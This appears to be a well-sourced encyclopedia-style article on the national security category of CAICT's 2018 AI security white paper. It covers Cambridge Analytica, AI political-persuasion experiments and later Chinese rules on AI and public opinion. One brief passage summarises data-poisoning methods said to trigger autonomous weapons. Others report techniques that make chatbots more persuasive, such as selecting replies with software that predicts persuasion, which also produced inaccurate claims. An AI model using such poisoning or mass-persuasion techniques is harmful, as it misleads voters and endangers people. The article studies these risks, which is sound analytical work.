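# National security risk in the 2018 AI Security White Paper of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

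## The 2018 white paper and its national security category

The *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) is a policy study of the dangers and security uses of artificial intelligence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, released it in September 2018. The paper sorts the risks of AI into six categories. The last, "national security risk" (国家安全风险), covers threats to a country's military security and to the security of its political system, so it can include both an armed drone and a political message on a phone. The category combines these threats partly because of the paper's own argument and partly because of how China's leaders had defined national security some years earlier.

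### CAICT and its white papers

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications and the electronics industry. A Chinese book on AI security, *人工智能安全(精装版)*, attributes the white paper to CAICT's Security Research Institute and dates it 18 September 2018. The white paper has no legal force. It presents its definitions as the view of a "project team" and ends with a chapter of suggestions.

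Triolo and Stix, in *Online Symposium*, a collection of expert comments on the white paper, described CAICT as a key government think tank on technology, but one with competitors. Several state bodies and advisory groups wanted to lead AI governance at the time, and no single regulator was in charge of the field. CAICT has since remained an adviser with close ties to its ministry. In 2020, under the guidance of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, it worked with Baidu, Tencent and other partners to write an AI security framework as a guide for companies, *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020). CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), is also a framework for industry to adopt.

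Readers of English know the 2018 paper mainly through the excerpts in *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a translation project now at Stanford University. The excerpts include the framework, definitions and recommendations, but omit the chapter that discusses each risk in detail. A few sentences of that chapter are available in English because Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, quoted them in the *Online Symposium*. For most purposes, the translated definitions are the text to use.

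The Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (freedom from accidents and defects) and security (protection against enemies). DigiChina's translators put "security" in the title and in the name of every category, but wrote of the "safe and steady development" of AI on the same page. Other translators keep both words. The summary of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), a Georgetown University translation of a similar Chinese document, refers to "security and safety standards", and Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, joins the two with a slash. In Chinese, *anquan* covers everything on CAICT's list, which begins with software defects, often classed as safety problems by English-speaking engineers, and ends with weapons and political stability.

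### National security before the white paper

Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security concept" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Communist Party's new Central National Security Commission. He named eleven fields of security, including military, economic, cultural, societal and information security, and made political security the foundation of the rest. In official usage, political security means the security of the political system, including Party rule and official ideology. One heading in 国务院新闻办公室's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), the Chinese government's white paper on national security, is still an instruction to keep political security first. A state institute writing about national security in 2018 was very unlikely to leave out the political system.

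The State Council, China's cabinet, made AI a national priority on 20 July 2017, when it released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) summarised the plan as a strategy for taking the lead in AI by 2030. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quoted the plan's call for AI to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a sequel on data security, cited another passage, on AI systems for monitoring, early warning and control in public safety. The cabinet was therefore promoting AI for defence and domestic security a year before CAICT described it as a danger to military and political security.

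Chinese officers already called the military side of this programme intelligentization (智能化), meaning the use of AI in weapons, command and operations. The term comes from a theory that war develops in stages, which 飯田 (2020) explained in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of Chinese military writing. Mechanised armies win by destroying people and equipment with matter and energy, and informationised war adds information as a third element. In intelligentized war, AI shares in command decisions and unmanned machines do most of the fighting at the front, while people move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The battlefield also grows to include a "cognitive domain", the minds of national leaders and commanders. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, had found Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human judgment to follow. These were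 expectations about future war, and in October 2018, a month after the white paper, Major General Ding Xiangrong still gave the aim as narrowing the gap with the world's advanced militaries, according to CNAS.

### Three dimensions and six categories

CAICT's framework has three dimensions: risks, applications and management. Risks are the harm that AI may do to cyberspace, society and the state. Applications are the uses of AI in security work, from malware detection to credit checks. Management consists of the laws, standards, technical tools, assessments and trained staff meant to limit the risks and promote the applications. It also includes a domestic AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers where it is weakest.

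All six categories belong to the risk dimension. The examples below come from the DigiChina excerpts. The right-hand column gives the principle that seems to lie behind each category, though CAICT did not state these principles.

| Category | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A backdoor in a learning framework, the software with which developers build models | A weak point in software or networks, or an attack on them |
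| Data security | Bias in training data, or the disclosure of private data | The source of the trouble: data |
| Algorithm security | A "black-box" model whose decisions nobody can explain | The source of the trouble: the algorithm |
| Information security | Harmful content that AI helps to spread | The channel: content and its circulation |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, or physical injury | The victim: society |
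| National security | AI in military operations or in public opinion | The victim: the state |

Cybersecurity, data, algorithm and information risks arise in cyberspace. The white paper connects them to its wider categories in one sentence, which says that because AI is merging with the real economy, its cyberspace risks "will be more directly transmitted to society, the economy, and national politics". As more machinery, finance and administration run on AI, software faults can injure people more directly. An altered image that fools a vision program does no damage in a laboratory, for example, but can kill someone if it is in front of a driverless car.

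That reasoning accounts for accidents and attacks, but not for all the harms CAICT listed. Structural unemployment and the danger from a rival's accurate autonomous weapons both follow from AI that works as its makers intended. Neither requires a leak, a bug or a hacker, or anything to be "transmitted" from cyberspace. CAICT's 2019 summary of the white paper gave a better explanation. It traced the risks to the limits of the technology and the breadth of its use, and the second cause covers both unemployment and autonomous weapons.

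### Military security and the arms race

The white paper defines national security risk, in DigiChina's translation, as "risks to national military security and political system security" that come from applying AI "in military operations, public opinion, and other fields". The definition does not specify who applies the AI, which could be a foreign army, a domestic company or the state itself, and "other fields" leaves the list open.

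Kania's quotations in the *Online Symposium* give some of the missing detail on military risk. CAICT wrote that AI "can be used to build new-type military strike forces ...". Intelligent weapons would let operators fight from a distance, strike more precisely and confine a conflict to a smaller area, with AI running more of the process. The threat here is mainly another country's strength. Chinese officials whom Allen met in 2018 also worried about instability, he reported for CNAS, which endangers both sides regardless of who has the better weapons. One told him that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may be readier to attack. Others feared that states without agreed norms for such systems would misread each other and escalate by mistake.

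In a passage on ethics, the white paper advises China to "avoid an AI arms race between countries", which would answer this worry. The recommendation comes with no verification scheme or limit on any weapon. The closest the white paper comes to a method is a proposal later in the text that the governments of major countries set up a dialogue on AI development. He (2018), in *Security paramount in AI field*, reported for China Daily that on 18 September 2018, the date of the white paper, experts at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai presented an initiative that asked for efforts against the abuse of military AI.

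The same chapter, however, opens by telling China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition" in AI. It goes on to recommend breaking the foreign "stranglehold" on basic technologies and buying foreign companies for their core teams. The competition it describes is over industry and cyberspace, so a country could in principle compete over chips while holding back on weapons. But the 2017 plan directs all kinds of AI into defence, which makes this separation hard to maintain.

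Allen read the arms-race sentence as one of several signs that Chinese officials had begun to worry about a race. The others included a July 2018 speech in which Fu Ying, a senior legislator and diplomat, called for cooperation against the threat of AI, and a military scholar's private support for something like arms control. Allen also found that China was acting against the stated goal by developing autonomous weapons and exporting armed drones. In his CNAS report he declined to call the concern insincere for that reason alone, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He saw the strongest sign of bad faith in a paper China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

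Kania noticed that the white paper's passage on "a new round of arms race" names American and Russian efforts but omits the People's Liberation Army's own investment in intelligentization. The omission fits an institute under a civilian ministry, which has little to gain from commenting on its own country's military. Because the warning covers only other countries, it is not evidence that the Chinese military had accepted any restraint.

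### Public opinion and the political system

The translated text gives less detail on how AI might endanger a political system. The definition names public opinion as the field but does not elaborate. Kania's quotation includes the word "directly" for the military threat, but the DigiChina excerpts do not describe the political threat as indirect. The excerpts also do not mention Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. CAICT discusses that case in its 2019 paper.

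Later Chinese scholarship explains the mechanism more fully. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, an article on AI and political security published after the Party congress of October 2022, 张 and 徐 argued that AI can estrange some groups of users from mainstream ideology and weaken people's identification with the political system. They partly blamed a failure of gatekeeping and called for stronger human checks on what recommendation algorithms select. A feed that gives people what they like may be enough to cause this estrangement, without lies or foreign government involvement, if what they like draws them away from the official view.

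CAICT also counted AI among the remedies for these risks. Its list of six security applications includes "public opinion monitoring", which is meant to give the state a clearer view of online opinion, improve "social governance" and ensure national security. It also includes "information censorship", in which AI helps people review large volumes of harmful content quickly. None of the six applications is military, so the military risks in the national security category have no corresponding application.

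One argument for pairing the risk with the monitoring draws on computer security, where defenders use the same techniques as attackers. If someone can use AI to send thousands of tailored messages to a population, officials who read posts one by one will notice too late. 张 and 徐 applied this view to AI in general. They held that it both gives political security technical support and puts it at risk, and that the state should use the technology's strengths to adapt to its dangers. Other governments also look for covert influence campaigns and need some way to detect them.

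Unlike malware detection, opinion monitoring tracks what the public says, and a hostile campaign can produce the same rise in angry posts as a genuine grievance. An analyst needs a test to tell them apart, such as false identity, hidden funding or foreign direction, but CAICT's definition includes none. Kania objected in the *Online Symposium* that Chinese authorities interpret "harmful" content broadly and that "social governance" often includes coercive attempts to control society. Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, read the definition as aimed at anything that might impede the workings of government and Party. Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, added that the framework treats privacy as a matter of leaked data and leaves out the risks of mass data collection, which opinion monitoring depends on.

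The Taiwanese political scientist 洪 (2026), in *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊*, has since made the same criticism of Chinese legislation, which in his view puts AI at the service of regime stability and offers individuals no remedy. The white paper's recommendations support the critics, although a defender of CAICT could reply that a classification is not a rule and that lawmakers may add the missing limits. In response to accidents with immature AI products, CAICT advised the authorities to strengthen the "proper direction" of public opinion and so "reduce social anxiety". This advice concerned people's worries about AI itself and involved no manipulator. The critics are therefore right that the category, as CAICT wrote it, can cover dissent as easily as manipulation.

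Seven months before CAICT's white paper, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other organisations had defined political security differently in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report divides its subject into digital security, which includes hacking, physical security, which includes drone attacks, and political security. The political domain covers targeted propaganda and fake video, as CAICT's category might, but also surveillance, including by governments. Thomas Zeitzoff, a political scientist who contributed to the report, told American University that the big question was whether dissidents would find it easier to evade the state or the state would find it easier to track them. Opinion monitoring, which CAICT treats as a protection, can therefore count as a threat in the report. The report is also narrower than the white paper because it covers only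 deliberate misuse and excludes mass unemployment. CAICT's team may well have known the report, since Allen observed that Chinese government reports on AI often cite American think tanks. However, the translated excerpts do not cite it, and a shared interest in political manipulation does not prove borrowing, because the subject was widely in the news that year.

### Sorting by source and sorting by harm

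CAICT's six risk categories overlap. Data and algorithm security are named for where something goes wrong, while societal and national security are named for who is harmed, so one event can belong to several categories. For example, CAICT's 2019 paper describes how an attacker could induce an autonomous weapon to start up or attack by feeding it disguised information. The paper discusses this under the poisoning of training data, although the harm is military.

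The overlap is of some use to an institute that advises government. Engineers need to know the source of a fault to repair it, and officials need to know the harm to judge how serious the matter is and which ministry should act. But the overlap causes problems when someone counts cases or cites them as evidence. If a company takes personal data from a social network and uses it to aim political advertisements, the disclosure alone places the event under data security, and the advertisements place it under information security. Placing it under national security also requires showing a risk to the political system, which means giving some reason, beyond proof of the leak, to think that the advertisements could change what people believe or how they vote.

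## Cambridge Analytica as evidence of political manipulation

In March 2018, newspapers in Britain and the United States reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of some 50 million people through a personality quiz in order to influence American voters. CAICT published its white paper six months later, and in 2019 it cited the case as a misuse of AI that had affected elections. It is well documented that the firm obtained the data. Classifying the case as a national security risk also requires evidence that the firm's advertisements changed anyone's vote, and that evidence is much weaker.

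### From a personality quiz to voter profiles

Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL, a British group of companies, and sold voter profiling to American political campaigns. *Opinion of the Commission* (Phillips, 2019), a ruling of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, describes its scheme in detail. The method came from the University of Cambridge, where researchers had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook can predict scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could indicate a conservative and conventional personality. The researchers claimed that with enough likes their algorithm could judge a person better than a spouse could.

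Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, agreed in 2014 to turn this research into a product for SCL. He was a valuable partner because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook had just announced that new apps could no longer collect data on their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and connect the app to their accounts. When half of them refused to connect it, the app began to display a promise that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it then collected their Facebook user IDs. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, and through them it collected data on 50 to 65 million friends who had never opened it.

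Kogan used the survey respondents' data to train a model to learn which likes went with which answers. He could then score their friends from likes alone, though he generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. The partners matched the scores to American voter records, which linked the predicted personalities to voters' names and addresses. The last step was psychographic targeting, which means choosing messages for people according to these traits. A campaign might, in principle, send a warning about crime to anxious voters and a more hopeful advertisement to others.

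### CAICT's account of the affair

CAICT's fullest available account of Cambridge Analytica is one sentence in its August 2019 data security white paper. In it, CAICT says that the firm used ad targeting and behavioural analysis to push false political advertisements, steered voters' ideology and political views, and affected the course of the American election and Brexit. CAICT cited no source. The surrounding passage, on data abuse, also covers "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like, and Chinese apps that charged different customers different prices.

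The 2019 paper also warned that hostile forces at home or abroad could fake news footage of political leaders. Ordinary viewers could not tell such footage from the real thing, CAICT wrote, so its spread might cause unrest. As signs of the danger, the paper cited a convincing fake video of Mark Zuckerberg from June 2019 and the US Congress's worries about the 2020 election. It also described two ways to poison data, the attack it warned could set off an autonomous weapon. An attacker can corrupt the examples a model learns from, which shifts the line between what it accepts and rejects, or send false feedback to a system that learns from its users.

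CAICT presented Cambridge Analytica as political harm that had already happened, whereas it named no weapon that had misfired in the way it described and no riot that a forged video had started. For the claim about Cambridge Analytica to be true, the firm must have taken the data, predicted people's traits, used the predictions to target messages, and changed enough votes with those messages to affect a result.

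### What the investigators found

Two regulators confirmed that the firm took the data. The FTC ruled in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users about what it collected. The firm had gone bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' allegations as fact. The FTC announced that Kogan and the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had settled. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had better evidence. It searched 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported to Parliament on 2 October 2020 that the material confirmed its earlier account of the app.

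Neither the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nor the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined whether Cambridge Analytica's political advertisements were false, so their findings do not support the white paper's use of that word. One of the FTC's three counts concerned the promise to the app's users, and the other two concerned the firm's claims to follow a data protection agreement between Europe and the United States. The ICO studied how the firm handled personal data.

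SCL did predict voters' personalities, but its predictions were probably poor. The ICO found that SCL had no technology of its own and mostly used standard methods and free, widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. That included almost all of the roughly 30 million American voters in Kogan's data, who were friends of people who took the personality survey and had not taken it themselves. In internal messages, staff doubted the results and worried about their managers' public claims. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. A method that uses standard software can still be harmful, and it is easier for others to copy.

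SCL used its scores to find clusters of similar voters and had advertisements placed on Facebook for groups that the profiling had helped to define. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had played a part in the 2016 presidential election, and it found signs that SCL had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee. But it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

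The claim about Brexit fails because Kogan sold SCL data on American voters, which the firm could not have used in the British referendum. SCL considered profiling British voters in 2014 but did not go ahead. Cambridge Analytica did limited work on the UK Independence Party's membership data for Leave.EU, one of the campaigns to leave the European Union. The ICO concluded that the firm took no part in the referendum beyond these early enquiries.

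Some of the confusion probably comes from AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that built campaign software for SCL and also advertised for Vote Leave, the main Leave campaign. Its Vote Leave advertising used the campaign's own data and Facebook's ordinary tools for finding similar people. Byline Times (2020) complained that the British press had misreported the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as proof that the Leave campaigns had done nothing wrong. The complaint is fair, since the ICO had fined both Vote Leave and Leave.EU for breaking the law, but it does not support CAICT's claim that Cambridge Analytica was to blame.

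No investigator could say whether the advertisements changed votes. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, wrote in 2018 that we "may never know whether individuals were unknowingly influenced" (quoted in Society for Computers and Law, *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018). Investigators can learn from a seized server what a firm did with its data, but to find out whether an advertisement changed votes, they also need a comparable group of voters who did not see it.

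### Do matched messages change votes?

The best-known evidence for psychographic targeting comes from advertisements for consumer products. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, matching the wording to high or low extraversion or openness. Matched advertisements led to up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or general ones. The review *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* took this as an impressive hint of what third parties could do with such data, but added that Matz's team had not claimed it could target everyone.

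Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the study had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the people in an audience who are likely to respond. The two versions may therefore have reached different kinds of people, who would have bought different amounts anyway. Even if the whole effect was real, it is much easier to prompt a small purchase than a change of political loyalty.

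Most tests with political messages have not measured votes. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues showed ten real political advertisements from Facebook to 440 people, then repeated the test with 804. People found an advertisement more persuasive when its style suited their own level of openness. A 2025 follow-up reported its result in its title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. In both studies people judged the advertisements, and people can admire a political advertisement without changing which side they support.

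*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* came closer to measuring behaviour, because its participants could give money. They gave more to politicians whose AI-written messages suited their ideology. A participant who was one standard deviation more liberal gave about two dollars more, out of a hundred, to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message. This is some evidence that matching messages to ideology helps a campaign raise money from people who already agree with it, but CAICT's claim was about changing people's views.

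Field experiments have found that campaigns have little effect on how people vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found exceptions, including a campaign that had invested unusually heavily in finding voters who could be persuaded to oppose a candidate with unpopular positions, so good targeting may help in rare cases. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, cite the same work for a slightly higher estimate, that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

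A shift of less than a percentage point can decide a close election. If a campaign reaches a million voters in one state and half a per cent of them switch to its candidate, 5,000 votes change hands and the margin moves by 10,000. Nobody has established how many voters saw Cambridge Analytica's profiled advertisements in 2016 or what share of them switched as a result, so a defender of CAICT could suggest that something like this happened but could not show it.

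### Personalization and conversation

Language models made it possible to write a separate message for every voter, which Cambridge Analytica could not do. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailoring messages this way makes them more persuasive. They recruited participants online and had GPT-4 write each of them a 200-word message on one of four political issues. Some messages used up to nine true facts about the reader, such as age or party, some used false ones, and general messages used none. On average, the messages with true facts raised agreement by 4.83 percentage points over a control group, and the general messages raised it by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant, so the general messages may not have been better, but the study found no sign that targeting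 helped.

Matz and a colleague, Jacob Teeny, replied that this did not prove that personalization was useless. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find some benefit. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt and used demographic and political facts instead of personality traits.

A much larger study found a small benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers varied the models and their instructions at random, so they could estimate separately how much each of several changes added to persuasion.

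| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with software that predicts persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

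Conversation added at least about seven times as much to persuasion as personal information did. An ordinary conversation also adapts to the user, since the model answers the objections the person raises, but it does this without a profile or any of the data Cambridge Analytica took from Facebook. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Smaller studies have not always found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a general message. The *Science* study deserves more weight because it has far more participants, although the size of the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and how the conversation is set up.

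The main evidence on candidates comes from a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. David Rand, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though well above that of ordinary campaign advertisements. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in a test with 500 people on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. The model tailored its arguments to each person's stated preferences, so these figures reflect the combined effect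 of personalization and conversation.

The most direct comparison of chatbots with campaign advertising comes from Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, who ran two experiments with 19,145 people using models from 2025. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents, while others watched a 30 to 60 second video of a person making the case. Compared with a group that saw something unrelated, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. In the second experiment, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved opinion by 18.7 points and the weakest, Grok 4, by 11.8.

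These numbers are too large to carry over to an election. A single short video moved opinion by 13.5 points in the survey, whereas real campaigns usually move votes by less than one point. Chen and colleagues asked about policies instead of candidates, and they asked immediately afterwards, before anyone could forget the argument or hear the other side. The chatbots' lead over the video is more informative than the size of either effect, but it partly reflects time and attention, since a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

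How the models persuade is less clear. The *Science* study found that models were most persuasive when told to pack their replies with factual claims. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found that it helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. More factual claims also brought more errors, and in the most persuasive set-ups of the *Science* study, almost 30 per cent of the checkable claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A persuasive chatbot could therefore produce the false political content that CAICT's sentence describes even if nobody told it to lie.

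A defender of CAICT can reasonably answer that one weak example does not refute a risk if later systems persuade better or more cheaply. Chatbots are both more persuasive and cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop and used other software to choose its most persuasive replies. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A party, company or foreign government could do the same without any AI developer's permission.

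It is uncertain whether voters would listen. The participants in these experiments were paid, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine. Distrust could also weaken the effect, as the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) indicates. But people who already ask a chatbot for news or advice would not have to seek out a political conversation, and might not notice that they were in one.

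The newer evidence therefore makes political manipulation by AI more plausible than it was in 2018, but by a different method from the one CAICT described. Cambridge Analytica's method depended on personal data, and a law against taking such data would have hampered it. A chatbot can persuade people without having any information about them. Vargiu and Nai therefore ask who controls these systems, and suggest requiring companies to disclose what they train their models to do and to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

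## Political and military AI risks in Chinese policy, 2019 to 2023

Between March 2022 and August 2023, three sets of binding rules on AI and online content took effect in China, all of them concerned with public opinion. Regulators introduced them without waiting for proof that targeted messages change votes. The armed forces and the foreign ministry dealt with military AI separately, so the political and military halves of CAICT's national security category went to different institutions. CAICT itself had already turned to other ways of classifying risk in its 2020 and 2021 papers.

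### Three later classifications

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, finished a white paper on AI security standards in October 2019. In CSET's translation, the paper "primarily focuses on the security of AI itself". TC260 defined a risk as the possibility that a threat exploits a weakness in an AI system, so it listed both attacks and weak points. The attacks include model stealing, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. The weak points lie in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. The paper covers the abuse of AI under a separate heading.

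National security is not among TC260's risk headings, although the preface puts it first among the concerns that AI has raised. Political or military harm could fall under abuse, or under a separate section on the implications of insecure AI. The 29 institutions that wrote the paper included Baidu, Huawei and IBM's Chinese subsidiary, but no military body. TC260's existing work was also far from military matters. It dealt with such things as iris scanners and smart door locks, and TC260 had not yet issued a security standard for AI itself.

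CAICT's framework of December 2020, by 魏 and colleagues, identifies risks at eight stages of an AI system's life, from the first idea to disposal. These include inadequate testing at the verification stage and private data left in a discarded system. One item, on AI that gets out of control in use, covers both national and social security. The only danger it describes is forged news video of political leaders, which CAICT had already warned about in 2019. The framework does not discuss military AI.

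魏 and colleagues also limited what companies were expected to do about political harm. Their framework deals with flaws in AI systems and the infrastructure beneath them, and leaves misuse mainly to laws and regulators. In one of their examples, which helps explain this division, a Belgian political party made a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to follow him out of the Paris climate agreement. It caused an uproar even though a notice at the end said the speaker was not really Trump. The software had worked as intended, so an engineer would have had no fault to fix.

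The third paper, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), came from CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. Its preface lists stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. The preface mentions national security only in a quotation from Xi Jinping's October 2018 speech to the Politburo, which TC260 had also cited.

| Paper | Organising idea | Place of national security |
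|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2018 | Where a fault arises, or who suffers | One of six categories, both political and military |
| TC260, 2019 | Attacks and weak points | Named in the preface, but in no risk heading |
| CAICT, 2020 | Stages in a system's life | One item, shared with social security, on forged videos of leaders |
| CAICT and JD, 2021 | Qualities that make AI trustworthy | In the preface, within a quotation from Xi |

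None of the three later papers is organised around the 2018 category. By 2020, forged video was the only political risk left from that category, and the military risks had been dropped. The change probably has more to do with the papers' readers than with the government's priorities. CAICT wrote the 2018 paper as a general policy study, whereas the later three offered standards and methods to industry, and companies can do little about foreign military threats.

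The political part of the 2018 paper's national security risk later reappeared under a different term. In May 2023, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023) warned that generative AI had brought new risks to "online ideological security" (网络意识形态安全), which it listed ahead of data security and personal information. The new term is narrower than national security, since it doesn't cover weapons or offline politics, but it describes what the state wants to protect more directly than "public opinion" does.

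### What the rules on public opinion require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on all three sets of rules. Other bodies signed them too, including the police ministry and the industry ministry to which CAICT belongs.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, apply to software that selects, ranks or generates what people see online. Companies may not use it to create fake accounts and likes, or to influence public opinion by rigging trending lists and search results. However, they must help the state steer opinion by giving prominent places, such as home pages and trending lists, to content that fits "mainstream values".

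The provisions let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that a platform uses to profile them. Users who do both are harder to target with messages matched to their personality, the method that Cambridge Analytica tried to sell. The provisions also forbid unfair price differences based on a customer's habits, another abuse that CAICT had described in 2019.

Rules on deep synthesis followed on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the official term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Providers must verify their users' identities, review inputs and outputs, and have a procedure for refuting rumours. They must also visibly label content that could mislead the public. Nobody may use the technology to make fake news. Labels might be needed because detection software recognises the kinds of forgery it was trained on but often misses those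 made with newer methods, as 魏 and colleagues explained in 2020. Labelling content when it is made avoids this problem, but only if the maker obeys the law.

The interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a model used only inside the armed forces.

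Companies have adopted these political prohibitions in their own terms of use. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 company policies with eight government policies from China, the European Union and the United States, and identified 314 kinds of risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek covered the widest range of risks and was the only company compared that served all three markets. The researchers warned against treating wide coverage as a merit. They wrote that when regulators push companies to prevent "subverting state power" or "damaging state interests", the result is censorship. This supports the objection that critics had raised to CAICT's category in 2018, that it could cover dissent as easily as manipulation. By 2023, equally broad prohibitions had legal force.

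### Public opinion attributes and social mobilization capacity

All three sets of rules place extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或社会动员能力). CAC and the police ministry defined this term in separate provisions issued in November 2018. A service qualifies if it is on a list that includes forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming. It also qualifies if it gives the public another channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in particular activities.

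The test concerns what a service makes possible, whether or not its provider has done any harm. A video app with a comment section qualifies even if its users post only recipes, while factory software that detects cracks in steel does not. A public chatbot is harder to classify because it talks to each person separately and need not connect users with one another. But it can give millions of people the same account of a political event, which is a good reason for a regulator to include it. The test has no fixed threshold for the number of users, so a cautious company will tend to assume that its service qualifies.

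The provider of a qualifying service must carry out a security assessment or hire an outside firm to do it, and send the report to the local internet regulator and the police. The report is due before the launch of a new service, or of a new technology that greatly changes a service's influence on opinion. An assessment may also be required after a surge in users or the spread of illegal content that existing safeguards failed to stop. The report covers the protection of personal information and the handling of complaints. It must also show that the company can identify its users, keep records of what they do, stop prohibited content and give technical help to the authorities. Much of what the assessment treats as security is therefore the state's ability to trace and stop political messages.

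The provider must separately file its algorithm with CAC's online registry within ten working days of starting the service, giving the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment, among other details. If the documents are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company displays on its site or app. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have imposed both duties on every public service. The final version limits them to services that meet the test, but the test is broad, which reduces the practical difference.

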